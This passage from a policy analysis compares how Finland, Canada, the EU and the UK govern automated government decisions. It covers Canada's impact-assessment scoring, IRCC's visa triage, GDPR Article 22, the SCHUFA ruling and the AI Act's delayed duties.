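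For the Tax Administration, automation saves about €7.60 per decision, and the new duties cost about 4 cents. The comparison overstates the cost of real-time review a little, because the €110 million would pay staff to do the work themselves. With 1,600 working hours a year, 2,000 people would have about 13 minutes for each decision. If officials spent only one minute approving each of the software's decisions, the cost would fall to about €8 million a year. But Finnish law doesn't count that kind of formal approval as a human decision, and such approval would probably catch very few errors.

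The student aid figure is less certain. A decision by an official cost Kela €52.96 and an automated one about half as much, so 270,000 automated decisions would save €7.2 million. Elsewhere, the bill gives the number of automated decisions as about 130,000, which would reduce the saving to €3.4 million.

People also get answers sooner. The Finnish Centre for Pensions issues certificates showing that someone working abroad still belongs to Finland's social security system. Its software issues one within a day, while the average for all such certificates in 2020 was 46 days. With automation, about 90% of individual taxpayers have their assessment completed in June or July instead of at the end of October.

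These figures cover only the gains to agencies and most of their clients. To judge whether later review is an adequate replacement, one would also need to know how many people request it, how long they wait and how often they win. The two acts don't require agencies to publish any of this. Suppose 1% of the Tax Administration's automated decisions were wrong and one in ten of the people affected requested a review. There would be 14,500 requests, and the other 130,500 errors would remain unless the agency found them itself. The duty to monitor quality is therefore at least as important as the right to a review. An agency could partly fulfil that duty by having officials re-decide a random sample of cases.

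### Citizens as quality controllers

Law professor Riikka Koulu and her colleague Esko read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the government was drafting the law. They found that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent", according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. In their view, the process was effectively meant to let agencies keep their existing systems.

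The government reports that in June 2021 it held small-group hearings for ministries, agencies, municipalities and private bodies with public duties. Citizens could also take part through written consultations and a public hearing, but those who would run the systems had the most detailed influence.

Koulu and Esko also object that the system relies on citizens to find its errors. Someone who doesn't understand how software reached a decision may not know there is anything to complain about, and people tend to assume computers are correct. As systems become more complex, fewer people may complain, and the agency would learn less about its mistakes. The notice in the letter helps only a little, because it tells the woman that her case was automated but leaves her to work out that the software mistook back pay for regular wages.

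The government argued that citizens would benefit from faster decisions, more equal treatment and fewer human errors, and that officials would have more time for difficult cases. Some agencies doubted that officials would gain time, because agencies adjust staff numbers to the workload. The government also described the review as quicker, simpler and less formal than an appeal. These are real advantages, and Finland did far more than Sweden, which only added a provision to its administrative law allowing automated decisions. But these are benefits that officials expected citizens to get, and they don't answer the complaint that hardly anyone consulted citizens.

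Before the law, some Finnish agencies already used a more cautious arrangement. The Finnish Forest Centre automated only decisions that granted support to forest owners. At Kela, officials made every decision to refuse all or part of a claim for travel or medical costs. Kela could also have officials decide whether to end a housing allowance. If an official's decision costs about €26 more than an automated one, as with student aid, having officials handle all 70,000 terminations would cost roughly €1.9 million a year. That seems a reasonable price for checking decisions that could leave people unable to pay the rent, and Kela could still automate the millions of decisions that give people what they asked for.

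## Canada's directive: more oversight as the stakes rise

Unlike Finland's law, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that advises an official as well as software that decides alone, and it applies to both machine learning and fixed rules. Before using such a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire that scores the risks. The higher the score, the more oversight the directive requires.

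The directive is an instruction to departments, not an act of parliament. It comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, and took effect in April 2019. The latest amendments, dated 24 June 2025, aimed to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

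About 97 federal institutions have to follow the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered even if it only gives an official a score or a summary of someone's file. Software that only does calculations or applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, is not covered. The directive would probably have covered a scheme like Robodebt, since no statute told officials to average people's income. It also excludes national security systems, systems from before April 2020 that haven't changed significantly, and the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute. In Finland, by contrast, the tax authority was one of the main reasons for having a law on automated decisions.

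### How the questionnaire sets the level

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk:

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the groups affected, legal authority | 22 |
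| System | What the system can do and who developed it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its results, whether it keeps learning | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the service it belongs to | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias | 55 |
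| Total (raw impact score) | | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department is reducing those risks, for example through consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If it earns less than 80% of these mitigation points, the raw impact score stands. If it earns 80% or more, it can deduct 15%:

Final score = raw impact score × 0.85

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is above 75%.

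The deduction can determine whether a person has to make the decision. For example, a system with a raw score of 95, or 56%, falls in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to about 81, or 48%, which moves it to Level II, where software may decide alone.

High stakes aren't enough to put a system in Level III either. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be in Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other four areas to reach Level III. A real system would get some of these for using personal data, but it is odd that the questions about data can add more points than those about what happens to people.

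Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it. Departments have to complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when there should be fewer unknowns.

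### One assessment from start to finish

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses two tools to help process work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools follow fixed rules written by staff and can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer still makes the final decision. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the points for every answer. The maximums below come from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had fewer questions.

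| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 22 | 44 |
| Total | 52 | 126 |

The raw score was therefore 41%, which is Level II. IRCC earned 35 of 46 mitigation points (76%), two points short of earning the deduction. Even with the deduction, the tools would still have been in Level II.

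Some of the answers are debatable. IRCC agreed that the stakes were "very high", which added four points. It also answered that the decision would have "little to no impact" on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and each of these answers added only one point. It reasoned that the tools can't refuse anyone. But the questions are about the effects of the decision, and a work permit decision determines whether someone can legally earn a living.

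IRCC also answered that the algorithm would not be a "(trade) secret", but stated elsewhere on the form that it may not disclose the rules to the public. Both statements can be true if "trade secret" means something a vendor hides from the government, though the rules would still be secret from applicants.

The tools were about a dozen points short of Level III, so a stricter team might have rated them Level III. In this case the higher rating would have made little difference to applicants, because officers already made every final decision, but IRCC would have needed compulsory training courses for staff and approval from its most senior official.

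### What each level requires

This table follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, so the final wording may differ in places.

| Point of oversight | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use: testing | Accuracy, bias and human rights | Same | Same | Same |
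| Before use: peer review | None | At least one expert | Same as Level II | At least two experts |
| Before use: study of effects on different groups | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before use: approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| During the decision | Software may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
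| After the decision: explanation | General explanation online | Also an individual explanation of any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| After the decision: recourse | Department tells people how to challenge the decision | Same | Same | Same |

A person therefore has to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the same dividing line. At Level II, the directive would let software refuse an application without human involvement, as long as the applicant received an explanation.

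Oversight increases with the stakes before and during the decision, but hardly at all afterwards. The draft says that ways to challenge a decision should be "timely, effective, and easy to access" at every level. But the draft doesn't create an appeal where none exists, so someone facing a Level IV decision may have no better remedy than someone facing a Level I decision.

### Visa triage: software can approve but never refuse

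IRCC's software for visitor visas began as a 2018 pilot on online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced it was extending the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The software, which IRCC classes as AI, combines rules developed by officers with "advanced analytics".

Suppose two sisters apply for visas to attend a wedding in Toronto. The elder visited Canada six years ago, and the younger has never applied before. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives certain people whom Canada has approved in the past ten years as an example of routine cases, so the software might find the elder sister eligible, meaning that she meets the conditions for a visit. An officer would then check whether she is admissible, for instance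 whether she has a serious criminal record, and make the final decision. The software would assign the younger sister's application to an officer based on its complexity, and that officer would assess the whole application.

Other IRCC tools go further. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what each one does:

| Applications | What the software may settle | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
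| Visitor visas from overseas | Eligibility, if positive | Completed |
| Work permit extensions and post-graduation permits | Eligibility, if positive | Completed |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part of routine applications, if positive | Completed |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Some final approvals | Completed |
| Electronic travel authorisations | Some final approvals | Not required, because the system is older than the rule |

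Automating only approvals makes sense because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals hurt different people. If the software wrongly finds the elder sister eligible, she loses nothing, and the public bears whatever risk her visit brings. If it wrongly refused the younger sister, she would miss the wedding and might have to explain the refusal the next time she applied.

The design also guards against automation bias better than Medicare's pilot, in which a clinician can just agree with the software. An IRCC officer receives no recommendation to refuse, and has to find the reasons for any refusal in the application.

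But applicants who are wrongly approved are unlikely to complain, so IRCC has to look for those mistakes itself. For the work permit tools, it checks whether officers reach the same positive findings as the software.

Sorting can also affect the people who aren't approved automatically. Say officers would refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the software takes out 400 who are clearly eligible. All 200 are among the remaining 600, so the officers refuse 33% of the applications they assess in full instead of 20%. An officer who gets used to refusing one in three might become more suspicious of every applicant they assess. IRCC trains its work permit officers not to let the sorting influence them and tells them in their manual that the groups are no guide to risk, but officers can still see how often they refuse people.

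Favouring people with earlier approvals may also pass on old mistakes. If officers used to refuse too many applicants from one country, fewer people from there now have an earlier visa to help them. Those without one would still get a full assessment by an officer, though it might take longer.

IRCC told Parliament in 2022 that the visa software shortens processing times. The saving in staff time is limited because an officer still handles every application. In a hypothetical example, if an officer spent 20 minutes on each application, including 12 on eligibility, and the software found 40% of applicants eligible, it would save an average of 4.8 minutes per application, or 24%. Waiting times also depend on staffing and the number of applicants, so IRCC would have to compare similar applications with and without the software to measure its real effect.

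If an officer refuses the younger sister, she can apply again or ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. If she wins in court, another officer usually reconsiders her application, probably long after the wedding. Challenging how the software sorted her application would be even harder, because IRCC keeps secret the work permit tools' rules and the spreadsheets that show officers the results.

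### Systems without an assessment

By late 2023, IRCC had published seven impact assessments, which it said was more than any other department or agency (IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to an MP's question). All seven were at Level II, and three of the systems didn't use AI.

An outsider would need a complete list of the systems the directive covers to tell how many assessments are missing. The government had published a first AI register by November 2025, but it had to assemble the register partly from access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that it had not kept a full internal list.

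IRCC's list shows how the exemptions work. Software can give final approval to electronic travel authorisations without an officer, which makes them among IRCC's most fully automated decisions, but the system is exempt from assessment because of its age. IRCC also lists assessments as "not required" for four sorting tools, including one for study permits, on the grounds that they don't make or recommend a decision. Under the government's guide, sorting based on clear legal rules is exempt, but the directive can apply to rules that people developed using their own judgement. IRCC describes the rules in these four tools as "developed by officers". The exemption may still be correct, but IRCC, which uses the tools, seems to have made that decision itself.

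Another IRCC tool gathers application information into one spreadsheet for officers, and the department lists the tool's assessment as "in progress". New systems must be assessed before they are used.

The Open Government Portal dates the release of the visa software's assessment to 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced the software's expansion. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the National Research Council wrote the expert review in 2018, before the directive existed, and that the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires. The reviewers had examined a pilot for one country, but IRCC published their report in support of a worldwide system.

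Officials have recognised some of these problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had wanted to know what standard they needed to meet, but "that wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca).

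IRCC told the MP that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect score on the relevant questions in the government's latest internal management review. That is some evidence that IRCC takes the paperwork seriously, and it had published more than other departments. But the absence of a finding means little unless someone independent has checked the answers, and a department can complete every required form and still underestimate a risk.

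### Can a department assess itself?

The department that wants the system answers the questions that determine how much scrutiny the system gets. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department also selects its own expert reviewers. At Levels II and III, one expert from another part of government is enough.

Small differences in the answers can change how much oversight is required. An employment insurance tool that organises officials' workload had a raw score of 30 out of 126 in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it in Level I, which at the time required no peer review and no notice to the public. Three more points would have moved it to Level II, which required both. An official who is keen to launch a tool could keep it at the lower level without lying, by choosing the milder of two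 reasonable answers a few times.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve every assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. Departments would also record complaints and overrides and use them to correct the system. Allegheny's screeners could have used such a process when their scores were wrong. Having to sign would give a senior official a personal reason to read the summary, but the department would still be attesting to its own compliance.

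Self-assessment is still useful. Because IRCC had to publish its answers, outsiders can see that it rated the stakes very high and the impact slight, and can challenge those ratings. The scoring also gives agencies a reason to choose safer designs, since IRCC would have found its "little to no impact" answers much harder to defend if the tool could refuse people. But the questionnaire can't show that the system works. It doesn't require the evidence that Green's institutional oversight would, and Amsterdam's model had passed more thorough reviews before its live pilot failed.

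The score would matter less if the directive required a human decision whenever a system, whatever its level, would refuse, reduce or end something a person depends on. IRCC already works this way, so the rule would cost it almost nothing, but it would cost much more for an agency that automatically ends large numbers of benefits each year. Such an agency might reasonably ask for an exception where the facts are beyond dispute, such as when a pensioner has died, but it would have to justify the exception to someone outside the agency.

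## When European and British law requires a human

Canada's directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, whereas European Union law gives a right to the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU, but replaced it with a more permissive one in February 2026. Both versions cover software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning.

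### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as ending their housing benefit. Software can make such a decision alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

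Public agencies mostly need the exception for decisions authorised by law. A benefit claimant rarely has a contract with the state, and consent means little when refusing it could leave someone unable to pay rent. Finland passed its statute to meet this exception. If a decision uses sensitive information, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or religion, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

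Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to human review of only some automated public decisions. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 leaves the safeguards to national or EU law when an agency relies on that law to make the decision. The GDPR's preamble recommends human intervention in every case but isn't binding, so protection can differ between countries.

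The word "solely" limits the right even more. If an official takes a meaningful part in a refusal, Article 22 doesn't apply, however much the software influenced the official. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the value of the GDPR's rules because this limit excludes many kinds of automated decision.

### When an official's involvement counts

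The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has endorsed guidelines on what makes human oversight meaningful. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

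An official who approves four hundred refusals in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. If she opens none of the files, she is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no refusal goes out without her approval. Legally, though, the decisions are solely automated, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions. A claimant would have trouble proving that the official never opened the file, because the letter shows her name but not how long she spent on the case.

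In March 2025 the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on more practical advice. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) covers the reviewer, the technology, the working process and the organisation's management. One of its main tests is whether reviewers can take into account facts the algorithm can't. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary payment look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. AP warns that if reviewers can't consider such facts, the decision may still be solely automated.

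AP also asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. Allegheny's screeners did, which let them correct faulty scores. But more information may not be enough. In one of AP's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership skills, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9. The interviewer may accept the score because an impression is harder to defend than a number. In another, a company that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to side with policyholders too often. Medicare's contractors have a similar financial interest, even if none of them has given such an order.

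AP calls its document a tool, not a checklist, because what counts as meaningful depends on the context. This is reasonable, but it gives no clear standard for agencies to follow or claimants to cite. AP also warns that focusing on the reviewer can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is itself unethical. A Dutch official who read every page of a mother's file could still have demanded that she repay all €10,000 of her childcare allowance, because that was how the courts read the law.

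### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

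The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

The Court wanted to prevent a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

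The case concerned private credit, but the reasoning could extend to a city that buys risk scores from a company. The score would probably count as the decision if the city refused 97 of every 100 applicants with a high score, but probably not if it refused 55 of every 100 such applicants and 45 of every 100 others. The Court set no percentage, so an agency has to know how often its staff depart from the score and be able to show why.

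The law is less clear when an agency calculates the score itself, as Amsterdam did. The same organisation then produces the score and makes the decision, so the person knows whom to ask, and the loophole that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way. The agency could still break Article 22 if its officials follow the score without real thought.

### What the AI Act adds for public authorities

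The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems even when an official makes the final decision. Its strictest general rules concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these by use, and includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, and Amsterdam would have been both.

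Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Dutch benefits office would have struggled to meet this standard, because it gave officials high-scoring applications without telling them why the scores were high.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most such systems. It must identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

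Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out the conditions: the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A claimant can use the explanation in an appeal, but Article 86 doesn't require the agency to reconsider the decision.

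The AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 doesn't, because its duties still apply when a human signs off. But it covers less software. According to the European Commission's FAQ, AI can include programs that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, as well as machine learning. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and South Africa's income check probably wouldn't count as AI. If fixed-rule software recommends a refusal and an official properly considers it, neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, although the GDPR's general duties still do.

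### Which duties apply now

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that postponed them. It gives as reasons late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that several countries had still not appointed all the authorities they needed.

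| Rule | Start date for benefit systems |
|---|---|
| Limit on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | May 2018 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI, including some social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |
| Oversight by design, trained overseers and rights assessment (Articles 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
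| The same three duties for systems already in public use by then | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the date most of the rules took effect, but doesn't mention this right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the later date determines the right's reach in practice. A claimant loses nothing by asking for an explanation now, but an agency has a reasonable argument for refusing.

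The amendment also lets public bodies refer to their existing data protection assessment in the rights assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. This should save work, though a team could reuse an old document without thinking again about the people affected.

The date for older systems creates an awkward incentive. A city that launches a benefit model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that launches in mid-December has to comply from the first day. The first city loses its extra time if it significantly changes the model's design, so it has a reason to put off repairing a fault. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports similar criticism of the delay. The problem is worse for private companies' older systems, which have no final deadline. (The Commission's list of questions gives 31 December 2030 for public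 authorities, but the regulation, which is the binding text, gives 2 August.)

Article 22 may also change. The Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, and member states' governments agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The current wording stays in force until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

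### Britain permits most automated decisions

Fieldfisher's *Article 22 Automated individual decision making, including profiling* shows that the old British rule had the same structure as the EU's. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules don't apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

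Software may now make most significant decisions alone. The main restriction is on sensitive information such as health data, which an agency can use for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Solely automated decisions also cannot depend on recognised legitimate interests, a new legal ground for using data.

In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone using personal data. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

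Suppose a man with £9,000 in savings applies for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. Software following fixed rules counts his account twice and rejects his claim because the total, £18,000, is over the £16,000 limit.

| Question | Before 5 February 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Could software refuse him alone? | Yes, because a 1998 act lets computers make social security decisions | Yes |
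| What did the agency have to tell him? | In writing, that software alone had made the decision | Information about the decision, in no set form |
| How long did he have to ask for a person? | One month | No limit in the act |
| What could he ask for? | Reconsideration, or a new decision not made by software alone | Human intervention, and a chance to give his side and contest the refusal |
| When did the agency have to respond? | Normally within one month | No deadline in the act |

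The reform permits nothing new in this man's case, and the old rules set more definite deadlines. The minister can restore such deadlines through regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve. The man can also use the ordinary benefit procedure, asking the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider and then appealing to a tribunal. He would get the missing payments through that procedure, since Article 22C lets him challenge the decision but doesn't mention back pay.

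The reform makes more difference to an agency without such an act. A local council that runs a hardship fund would previously have had trouble justifying refusals by software alone. Now it can automate them if it avoids sensitive data and provides the safeguards. But many people apply because of an illness or disability, so the council would often still need a specific legal basis.

Police and intelligence services have their own versions of these rules. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, without anyone having to ask. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if no human has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it, so their rules on automated decisions would not apply if an officer could have intervened but never looked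 at the decision.

### The official who signs, and the duty to inquire

For ordinary public decisions, the new act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. A decision that an official merely signs without considering it therefore still counts as solely automated. If the involvement is meaningful, Article 22C gives the person no protection, even when the software strongly influenced the official. The minister can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and so could narrow or strengthen the protection.

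DWP is testing a machine-learning model that selects live Universal Credit claims for review. If it selects the claim of a woman who works irregular shifts, an official asks for her bank statements, reads them and decides whether her payments are correct. Because the official makes that decision, the Article 22C safeguards probably don't apply to it. The model's selection of her claim might count as a significant decision of its own if being reviewed affects her seriously enough, but the act doesn't settle this.

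In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule of British public law can protect people in this position. The rule comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability, but had little time to select the next year's intake. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's scheme to replace the schools.

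The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could make a reasonable selection without them.

Huq applies this to officials who use AI. If an official relies heavily on a recommendation, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an agency has to find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. A minor sorting tool would need less investigation than a system whose recommendations officials nearly always follow.

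An official reviewing individual claims can't do much of this work. Suppose the DWP model selects 1,000 claims and officials find nothing wrong with 700 of them. An official who handles 20 would find nothing wrong with about 14, but couldn't tell whether disabled people were getting a disproportionate share of the needless reviews. DWP could find out by comparing the selected claims with a random sample. Under Huq's approach, a duty that arises when an official makes a decision would therefore push the department to test the system beforehand.

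Findings about another DWP machine-learning model suggest that such tests matter. DWP already used that model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that an internal DWP analysis, released to the campaign group Public Law Project, had found differences in how the model selected people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP defended the system partly by pointing out that a person always makes the final decision. That is a fair answer to complaints about wrongful refusals, but it does not address complaints about who is selected for review.

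The *Tameside* duty also gives courts limited grounds to intervene. Huq explains that the agency mainly decides for itself how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests stricter review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a system, the more central information about it becomes to a rational decision.

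Huq's argument seems strongest when software recommends a refusal and the official adopts it, and it fits DWP's test less well. If the official decides the woman's entitlement entirely from her bank statements, the model's accuracy may not be central to that decision. She would have to challenge DWP's choice to use the model to select claims for review. DWP could reply that it is running a live test to find out whether the model works, which would be a good answer if the test measures needless reviews as well as money saved.

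The equality duty in British law may be more useful against a biased selection model. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased.

Both routes normally require judicial review, which a person has to start promptly and within three months. The woman would need to know that a model had selected her, and then find a lawyer. If she won, the court would usually make DWP decide again, and DWP could lawfully reach the same result. But a ruling that DWP hadn't properly tested its model would affect everyone whose claim the model might select, so one case could lead to a systemic correction, which Australia's unpublished tribunal decisions did not do.

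### The arguments over the British change

The British government says the act will simplify data rules and encourage innovation while keeping standards high. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, has broadly supported it, according to Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data Use and Access Act*. There is also a practical case for letting software decide openly. Under a ban, an agency without a suitable exception may be tempted to add an official who approves everything, which costs money without protecting anyone.

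An agency could save a lot of money by letting software decide and providing human review only on request. If it refuses 100,000 claims a year, an official needs 15 minutes for each one and staff cost £30 an hour, having people make every refusal would cost £750,000 a year. If software decides and 5% of people ask for a human, the reviews would cost £37,500.

But as with appeals, many of the people wronged may never ask for a human review. If 5,000 of the refusals are wrong and one in ten of the people affected asks for one, at least 4,500 errors remain. Officials who read every refusal wouldn't catch all 5,000 errors either, but their chance of catching one wouldn't depend on the claimant's confidence or knowledge of the law.

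The reform's main weakness is that it moves protection from before the decision to after it. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the bill removed the right to meaningful human involvement for every decision that doesn't use sensitive data. It also warned that Parliament was missing a chance to improve the safeguards.

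Whether a decision uses sensitive data is a poor guide to whether it can ruin someone. Robodebt used wages and employment dates, which aren't legally sensitive, so the new main restriction, which covers sensitive data, wouldn't have stopped it. The scheme let people respond online before it charged them, but a right to make representations didn't help those who never got the letter or no longer had their payslips.

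Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the reforms as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Britain left the EU, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will get no redress. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI act and a new regulator.

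Parliament could deal with much of the problem through a smaller change, by extending the Article 22C safeguards to any refusal, reduction or repayment demand in which software made a recommendation, whoever signed it. Agencies would have to add a few lines to their letters and handle more requests for review. They would no longer gain anything by calling an official's involvement meaningful, and claimants wouldn't have to prove that it wasn't.
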